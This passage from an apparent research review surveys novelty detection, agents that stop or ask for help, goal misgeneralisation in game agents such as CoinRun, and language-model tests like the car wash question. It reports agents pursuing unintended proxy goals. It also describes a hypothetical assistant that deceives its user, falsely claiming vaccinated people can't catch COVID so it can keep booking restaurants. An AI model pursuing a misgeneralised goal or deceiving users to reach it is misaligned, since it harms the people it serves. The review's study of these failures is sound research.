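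They then applied this standard to a perfect novelty detector, which they could simulate because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. Across 27 sets of unusual images and two networks, it usually missed more than 7% of the errors, even when the unusual images showed entirely new kinds of object. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones.

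It also rejected many correct answers. One of the researchers' networks classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled a brightness setting and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. A detector that flagged every image at the doubled setting would correctly identify the images as unusual, but it would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

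Their standard is better for safety because it separates the columns of the table instead of the rows. But it changes how researchers test detectors more than how detectors work. Guérin and colleagues note that both kinds of detector learn from the same training data by the same methods. To measure errors, researchers also need the right answers for the conditions they test, so somebody has to think of the fire drill and decide that the robot should wait.

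### A shift that is easy to detect

Some recent results look more encouraging. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) studied a simulated walking figure whose controller chose its movements from camera images, and made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A separate network represented short sequences of images, and a detector measured how far these representations were from normal ones. The detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99. With false alarms in 5% of normal cases, it caught more than 95% of the cases with a heavier torso at every weight tested, including weights Zhao hadn't used to set it up.

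Using the alarm to improve the walking was much harder. Retraining the controller on the new conditions damaged its normal walking, and applying a single correction everywhere damaged it severely. The best method learned a separate correction for each known change, which raised the average score by 5 to 8 points from about 26. By comparison, the uncorrected controller scored over 900 when Zhao made harmless changes to friction or damping. The detector could register a change, but it didn't indicate what to do about it and couldn't reliably distinguish one weight from another.

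This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies tried to detect different things. Zhao's detector monitored the figure when it was already walking badly, so it could respond to visible effects of the failure. That would also explain why the harmless changes caused the detector so little trouble. A simpler version, which compared each sequence with typical examples, classed about 99% of sequences as normal after the friction and damping changes. But it also classed 46% as normal after a change to the motors' gearing that cut the score to about 63. The hospital robot is a harder case than any of these, because it moves just as smoothly during the drill as on any other morning.

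### Guarantees for agents that may stop

Other researchers start from the decision to stop and ask what an agent would need in order to make it well. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an agent that imitates an expert and can stop at any point. They require two things:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the probability that the agent stops before the end is at most $\epsilon$.
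- **Soundness:** in the test environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops is at most $\epsilon$ more than the expert's cost under the same stopping rule.

An agent that always stops is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

To achieve both, the agent needs recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment. It also needs unlabelled recordings of the same expert in the test environment, which show the situations but not the actions. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows what a driver saw but not how she turned the wheel.

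The method keeps every policy that fits the training recordings and lets the agent follow one of them. A few of the others act as validators, and the agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The unlabelled recordings help choose validators that disagree early enough. If we draw 19 validators and one rival at random from the same pool, by symmetry the rival is the first to disagree in at most 5% of cases. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to every rival that fits the training recordings. For policies that don't act at random, the error in both guarantees shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of recordings.

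This works well for the fire drill. "Enter open doors" and "enter open doors unless there is an alarm" both fit the robot's ordinary mornings, but they require different actions when the beacon flashes. If one is the robot's policy and the other a validator, the robot stops. Green paint wouldn't stop it if no validator depended on colour, but it could if the engineers had also allowed "enter open doors in white corridors", which fits the same mornings. If they had allowed no policy that depended on alarms, the drill wouldn't stop the robot. The engineers are therefore judging what might matter when they choose which policies to allow.

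Completeness also doesn't limit how often the agent stops in the test environment, and Goel and colleagues can limit this only when the shift is limited. The basic definition has no penalty for stopping, so a robot that halted in the doorway and blocked the beds would still count as sound. They also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops, and penalties after that point count too.

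*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that needs no recordings from the new environment, because it can ask a mentor while it works. At each step, its payoff is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and it tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. The paper first proves that this is impossible in general if the agent asks about a shrinking fraction of its inputs. In the worst case, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into so many independent sections that the agent has to guess in most of them.

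They also prove that it becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Both the extra risk and the rate of asking then approach zero over time. The agent asks the mentor when an input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor chose the action the agent is now considering. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful because, apart from a logarithmic factor, the upper bound on the extra risk shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps.

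The result also assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If $\mu(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$ and every pair of inputs,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

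Let $x$ be the doorway during the drill and $x'$ the same doorway on an ordinary morning. If entering during the drill lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.2, and $x$ and $x'$ are only 0.01 apart, then $L$ must be at least 0.2/0.01 = 20, and the limit on the extra risk grows in proportion to $L$. The robot will ask for help at that doorway early on only if someone chooses a distance measure in which the beacon moves the input a long way.

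## Goal misgeneralisation as an unnoticed change in what matters

When what matters in a situation changes, an agent may get stuck or act at random, which an observer will soon notice. It may instead carry on as skilfully as before towards a result nobody wanted. This second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have studied it mostly in small video games, where they can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

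### Two goals that fit the same training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained networks. They define it as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. They judge whether the agent is acting capably by whether its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions. In a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the target's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a random path.

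Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, at least after a little extra tuning. Otherwise the failure is one of skill. (This is Rohin Shah of DeepMind, not the Shah of the experiment with digits and trucks.)

Friedl and colleagues give a more formal definition. Let $U$ be the utility function that the designers train on, $\tilde U$ some other one, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of conditions that training includes. The training has goal-environment ambiguity if the same policies are best for both functions in all of those conditions:

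$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally for $U$ throughout training but, in new conditions, acts optimally for a different goal $\tilde U$ and does very badly by $U$. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce such an agent if it may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and if training is ambiguous between two goals that diverge badly elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It means that a perfect training record can't rule out misgeneralisation, but it doesn't imply that a real training method is likely to cause it.

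These definitions fit Dreyfus and Dreyfus's point about networks that seem to fail to generalise, because the agent behaved all along as if it had the other goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. The hospital robot is a borderline case. It would still receive its written reward for a delivery during the fire drill, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition the fault lies in the reward. If $U$ stands instead for what the hospital wanted, the robot misgeneralises. Either way, training couldn't distinguish the two goals because it included no fire drill. The video games are clearer cases, since their reward is correct and the agent visibly fails to get it.

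### A coin that moved

The best-known case is CoinRun, the game in which Trinh and colleagues' agent jumped over the coin. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

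This is a relevance shift. In training, an agent could reach the coin by heading right, without knowing where it was. Once the coin can be anywhere, its position determines where the agent should go. Unlike the hospital's beacon, the coin appeared in every training level, but always in the same place relative to the wall.

An agent running right will often touch a coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared an agent trained on *CoinRun* with a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The program got the coin in 55.5% of levels and the trained agent in 59.1%. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and to keep from getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

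When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Randomising its position in more levels increased that likelihood further.

An agent can also cause a relevance shift by succeeding. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield destroys the next monster that touches the agent. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Partway through these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them when it could have collected more apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost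 exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Asking for help at the wrong moment

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent with the wrong goal could compensate by asking for help. They trained a weak agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert agent, standing in for a human supervisor, on levels with the coin in varying places. They then ran the weak agent on levels where the coin had been moved, using 1,000 random seeds for each experiment. Whenever an alarm triggered a request for help, the expert chose the action for that step. Asking for help carried no penalty, but they compared alarms at equal rates of asking.

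Five of the alarms measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent had sampled. Two more used the logits of those same actions, the raw scores a network converts into probabilities. The fifth used the entropy of all the action probabilities. The five did not differ significantly. With any of them, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely.

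But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what differed from training.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the one-class novelty detector. It did clearly better than the uncertainty alarms when applied to the agent's internal activity, but only slightly better when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels.

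Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked the expert for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It did much better than the uncertainty alarms and about as well as Deep SVDD. They suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert often takes a step before the agent has gone wrong. Deep SVDD on internal activity also asked throughout the level, and they found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so its better results are not evidence that it detected the coin.

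They trained two help policies on the test levels themselves to find out how well any alarm could do. This would be impossible in most real applications. Both policies got the coin far more often than the other methods, and more often than the expert playing alone.

| What the help policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
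| The weak agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy that received raw images consistently called on the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received the agent's internal activity tended to call on the expert near ledges. This worked well even without information about the coin, because a sizeable share of the coins lay on ledges, where the expert could choose the right jump.

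### Whether the agent represents the coin

Trinh and colleagues infer from this contrast that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If it did, they reason, a help policy trained on that state should have learned to ask for help when the coin appeared, as the other policy did. This would explain why the alarms that relied on that state failed.

Langosco and colleagues' results also support this. They compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

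The inference is plausible but indirect. A help policy trained on reward may learn a shortcut like any other network, and ledges may have been easier to use than weakly encoded information about the coin. The networks that classified images by their digits and ignored the cars and trucks still encoded them to some extent. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's internal activity would be a more direct test.

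The coin probably has little or no effect on the agent's internal state, but the experiments don't establish that it has none. The policy that read internal activity asked 7.3 percentage points less often when the coin was present. The limit on alarms then implies that the total variation distance between the internal states with and without a coin is at least about 0.07. That difference could come from the scenery where coins tend to lie rather than from the coin itself. However, Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the critic, and the maps occasionally highlighted the coin.

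### Why a monitor of skill reads normal

The uncertainty alarms measured whether the agent had a clear next action, and an agent heading for the wall usually has one. It can jump a ledge equally well with or without a coin on it. Such an alarm monitors the agent's skill, which hasn't changed, and does not detect whether the agent is pursuing the right goal.

The rate at which the agent requested help supports this. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold so that a given percentage of steps on the weak agent's training levels would trigger a request. On levels with moved coins, very close to the same percentage did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the expert's help changed some of the situations the agent got into, but overall the agent seems to have been about as uncertain as in training, much as the alarm in the two-cue example fired equally often before and after the change.

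Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may make the requests at the wall because it realises there is no coin and the level isn't ending as expected. This is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion that its internal state doesn't represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it never practised what to do there next. If so, the alarm detects only a gap in the agent's skill that happens to come after the mistake.

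Agents can also behave very consistently among unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested whether each object $A$ could be given a score $s_A$ such that the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

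$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although training had not rewarded consistent preferences. An observer watching such an agent choose between two new objects would have little reason to think the agent was outside its training.

Dreyfus's expected-reward signal, a sudden fall in the critic's estimate, would not help much either. In CoinRun the critic's estimate hardly depends on the coin, so it doesn't fall when the agent runs past. Suppose the estimate is 9 at the wall. Langosco and colleagues' agents discounted later rewards by $\gamma = 0.999$ per step and had no memory, so an agent standing at the wall without reward would get

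$$\delta_t = 0 + 0.999 \times 9 - 9 = -0.009$$

at every step, however long it waited. In another test, they let the agent run through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after it. The fall therefore came after the agent had missed the coin, and it would have sent the agent back to the wall instead of to the coin.

Even an agent that receives real rewards may learn from them too late to avoid damage. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back more slowly when few are left. As its skill improved, it cut down almost all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

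### Help-seeking in other tasks

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more tasks with YRC-Bench, a benchmark of 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. They compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when to take it back, and they deducted a penalty for each step the expert took.

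No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned before the test, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures of uncertainty did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10.

Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies directly on the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies did better when their input included the raw observations than when it came only from the agent's own network. They conclude that an agent trained only to do a task without help does not learn useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. This makes it less likely that the CoinRun result is specific to that game.

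However, the benchmark mostly tests failures of skill rather than goal misgeneralisation. Its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin. Uncertainty should be a better guide to failures of skill than to cases where only the goal is wrong. Yet asking for help at random is still competitive with asking when uncertain, which suggests that alarms based on uncertainty have problems even with failures of skill.

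### Noticing is not caring

A serious objection to treating goal misgeneralisation as a failure to notice is that better detection may not change what the agent does. If the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right, a coin in the middle of the level gives it no reason to stop or ask, even if it represents the coin perfectly.

Shah and colleagues describe a real agent that had the relevant information and did not use it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that went in a wrong order. Although the agent's inputs included its recent rewards, it kept following the new partner despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than it would have by acting at random.

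They also imagine a more capable system, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. It has learned to book restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she would prefer a video call, but it still books a table and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. This assistant notices the pandemic and treats it as important because the pandemic is an obstacle to booking restaurants.

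Weighing a change, one of the steps of recognition, means judging how it matters to the intended task. An agent that judges the change only by the wrong goal has therefore not weighed it in this sense.

| Case | Information the agent received | Step that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Running past the coin | An image with the coin in it | Registering |
| Collecting useless shields | A view of the whole grid, without monsters | Weighing, since it collected some apples but too few |
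| Following the wrong partner | Its own penalties | Registering or weighing; its behaviour doesn't show which |
| Booking a restaurant in the pandemic (hypothetical) | Alice's preference | Weighing |

None of these is simply a failure to respond. In the CoinRun experiment that step couldn't fail, because every alarm automatically called the expert.

The objection is right that noticing is not enough. By the same argument, improving an agent's ability to notice could be harmful if its goal is wrong, since the assistant's knowledge of the pandemic only makes it more manipulative. But the part of a system that notices can have a different goal from the part that acts. The help policy that saw raw images learned from the reward for the coin and called the expert when the coin appeared. The weak agent's goal never changed, yet the combined system got the coin more often than the expert did alone.

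So a system needs information about the change and a component that evaluates that information against the intended goal. In the experiment, the help policy met the second requirement only because it was trained on levels where the coin had been moved. An engineer who doesn't know what will change can't train it that way.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

The most obvious remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. Shah and colleagues report that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, but note that it is hard to anticipate all the relevant variety. Every training environment has many fixed features, such as the absence of a pandemic, and any of them might later change.

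The number of training cases that separate the intended goal from the proxy also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies mazes in which a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training only gets the average score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha$ is no more than $\varepsilon$, that mouse already scores well enough. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, ordinary training may never correct its behaviour.

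In one set of experiments on three games, ordinary training on randomly chosen levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals, though in one game 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so there seems to be no general safe figure.

Their alternative is to select levels by regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible score in a level $\theta$:

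$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives the agent more of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Ideally, training produces a policy whose highest regret in any level is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has no regret in any level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level the adversary could have chosen, including those the agent meets after training.

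In the experiments, every regret-based method trained the mouse to reach the cheese when 1% of the mazes had it away from the corner. The best combination of methods worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it calculated the best possible score exactly by solving each level, which is impossible in most real tasks. One method that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests. When no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary had nothing useful to select unless it could create such levels by editing others.

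This would help the hospital. If a simulator could produce alarms and evacuations, engineers would not have to guess how many drills to include, because the adversary would keep selecting drills for as long as the robot handled them badly. But the simulator would have to include alarms, and the reward would have to penalise blocking the beds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions in general form, that designers can train on the separating levels and that the reward is reliable there. The method finds the cases that matter only within a space of possibilities that people have to define.

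The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one goal object and then on another. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first object, even features irrelevant to the second goal. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A robot that first learns "enter open doors" on ordinary mornings and only later trains on drills might similarly keep some of its old goal. These were simple agents in mazes, but the result is a reason to include varied cases from the start of training.

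### Keeping several goals open

Another remedy is for the agent to keep several goals that fit its training and ask a person when those goals favour different actions. This resembles the validators that stop an agent when another acceptable policy would act differently. Shah and colleagues point out the main drawbacks. If the agent acts only when all the goals favour the same action, it may ask far too often. If it averages the goals instead, the result depends heavily on how probable each goal was assumed to be at the start.

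Armstrong and colleagues tested a version in CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and received no reward. An algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of both got the coin in 65.4% of levels. In another test, a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

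A single answer from a person was therefore very informative. But the agent needed experience of the changed levels before it could ask a useful question, so the method wouldn't have helped it with the first moved coin. Producing the right candidate goals is also the hardest step, because many goals fit the same training. Langosco and colleagues mention heading for a tall wall as another possible goal in CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues mostly worked for or with Aligned AI, and their algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it would find candidates in a less familiar task.

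A model can learn the wrong goal of asking questions even when it has all the information it needs. Shah and colleagues gave a language model, Gopher, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, where it should ask for the missing values before answering. When they gave it sums with no unknown numbers, it still asked for values, and in one case it asked for the value of 6.

A language model might also suggest which goals training has failed to separate. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo records of a mouse that had trained with cheese in or near one corner, and asked how the mouse's training might lead it to generalise badly. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from its location. The prompt had explained that the aim was to generalise the goal,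 which directed GPT-4 to look for flaws of this sort.

They then put the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a new reward on these preferences and used it for the last third of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes. The mouse became better at finding moved cheese for seven of the region sizes they tested. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place during training. In those mazes, rewarding the mouse for reaching the cheese favours the same routes as rewarding it for reaching the corner, so even a perfect reward couldn't have taught it the difference.

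## Whether language models find what matters in an altered problem

The argument that deep learning dissolves the frame problem depends on language models responding to what is relevant in a very wide range of contexts. One way to test this is to change a familiar kind of problem so that the usual answer is wrong. A model that relies on the problem's resemblance to others, rather than on what is relevant, will still give the usual answer.

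The best models of late 2026 are good at short written problems of this kind. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while SimpleBench reported 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company. The improvement since 2024 is large, but the three-point lead over people means little because each person answered only 25 questions. The scores also don't establish whether models would cope with a kind of trick that nobody has used before.

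### The frame problem as a written task

Shoko Oka's *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* tests 13 models from early 2025 or earlier on the frame problem. In the prompt, the model is a city guide and gets a list of ten facts, including a broken-down car, a block of flats that could collapse at any moment and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds a closed path and a train trip to a museum, and the model has to plan again.

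GPT-4o marked five answers from each model, giving each answer a score out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the nine small open models averaged more than 28. The marking is questionable, partly because GPT-4o marked its own work. Oka describes the answers of one small model and a compressed version of it as superficially identical, yet they scored 28 and 19. The prompt contains no map, so no particular route is correct, and the marks partly reflect how sensible an answer sounds.

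The larger models could clearly sort ten facts by relevance, but Dennett's last robot failed at a similar job because its list had no end. Testing a model on Dennett's own story would show even less, because philosophers have retold it since the 1980s and the model has probably read that the bomb comes out with the wagon. A better test would move the bomb from the wagon to a shelf, so that pulling the wagon out is the right choice, and check whether the model still objects to pulling it out.

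*ProRAC* tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, on predicting the results of actions in toy worlds of blocks, crates and lorries. It relates their typical errors to three classic problems:

- **Frame problem:** after an action, a model changed the state of an unrelated object, or failed to update a related one.
- **Ramification problem** (how to work out an action's indirect effects): a model moved a block off another block without registering that the lower block was now clear.
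- **Qualification problem:** a model failed to see that an action's stated conditions were met, or invented an extra condition.

The last comparison is loose, because the prompts in *ProRAC* listed every condition for each action, while the qualification problem arises because nobody can list them all. Most of these errors look like failures to keep track of facts, and the remedy supports this. *ProRAC* had the model apply one action at a time and write out the state of every object after each. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 52.2% to 100% on questions about the effects of actions in one toy world. The method resembles writing frame axioms, since the model copies every unchanged fact forward, and it works because a toy world contains few facts. In another world, where the description listed every connection between locations, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole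 state from 80% to 53.3%. Current models write long programs, which requires keeping track of much more than these problems do, so this kind of tracking is probably no longer a serious obstacle.

### The car wash

Language models had more trouble with a simpler question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a social media post whose writer wanted to have his car washed 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants he tried recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Commenters soon connected this with the frame problem, because the question doesn't mention the fact that matters most.

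In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (February 2026), Wunderlich reported asking each model the same question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, always chose driving, the correct answer, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the question, 71.5% chose driving, so many people got it wrong too. Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten further runs it gave the same reasoning but chose walking.

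*I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll by Opper, the company Wunderlich wrote for, found that 22 of 35 models answered that one should walk and 12 that one should drive. The question was famous by then, and in another Opper poll, one model's argument for driving rested partly on the fact that leading models which pass the test give that answer. A correct answer to this question therefore no longer shows that a model worked out what mattered.

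### Taking the hidden condition away

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may say "drive" because it has registered that the car must be there, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks this sort of question. (This is Yubo Li, not the Li of the experiments on novelty detectors.) Similarly, a hospital robot that waited at every door would pass a test made up entirely of fire drills. To separate the two explanations, they also ask about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require taking the car.

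They first examined seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. Let $s(d)$ be the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive", when the destination is at distance $d$. For a trip to a coffee shop, $s$ should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance. In fact both curves had much the same shape in every model:

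$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the seven models. Six of them recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. It scored 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and its shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6, which makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". These models seem to have registered that the car was needed, but they weighed that need against the distance instead of treating it as decisive. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may work differently.

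Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of problems and tried them on ten models, in the versions available in July 2026. Each problem offers an easy option, such as walking, and a demanding one, such as driving. In one version of each pair, an unstated condition makes the demanding option necessary. The other version changes as little as a single word to remove the condition, for example by replacing a couch, which nobody could carry home, with a lamp. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the demanding option when it is needed and $p_R$ how often it does so when it isn't, the model's selectivity is

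$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always chooses the demanding option has a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of zero.

| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
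| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Most of these models were good at finding an unstated condition. All ten acted on a condition that wasn't there more often than they overlooked one that was. The human raters had the same tendency, though less strongly than any of the models. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only problems on which the raters largely agreed.

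Models overlooked the need for something to be at the destination much more often than any other kind of condition. They chose correctly in 73% of cases with this condition, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When the errand was to go across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

The opposite error also appears in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a blogger's comparison of two models, includes a version in which the bat simply costs $1.00, so the obvious answer of 10 cents is correct. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 5 cents in all three runs. One puzzle is weak evidence, but the model seems to have learned to reject the obvious answer and to have done so here, where it was correct.

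The same tendency can make models mark such tests wrongly. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that mentioned the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on problems where the condition didn't apply. With a guide that left the condition out, it made no mistakes.

### Noticing an obstacle and carrying on

An obstacle is harder to take into account when the user asks for a plan and supplies many figures. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) created 1,145 such requests that are all impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the impossibility and declining to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%.

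These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers had a strong model attempt each request, kept those it failed and rewrote many of those it handled well until it failed them too. The comparisons between kinds of failure are more informative. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of cases, and in another 44.0% it recognised the trap but complied anyway. Its most common failure was therefore in responding to the obstacle or judging how much it mattered, not in noticing it.

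Models also did worse on requests containing more irrelevant numbers. This fits the idea that numbers prompt a model to calculate, though requests with more numbers may differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues took cases of knowing compliance from four models and asked the models about the impossibility without the surrounding task. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to use it, much as Dennett's R1D1 could have had every relevant belief and still not picked out the one about the bomb. The evidence supports this only in part. They chose cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about cases in which a model detected nothing.

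A short instruction to check first whether the task was feasible improved results substantially. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that had merely become more suspicious would also have improved. Li and colleagues' pairs can detect such indiscriminate suspicion. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the problem was missing. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed where a condition applied, but the model acted on absent conditions 31 percentage points more often.

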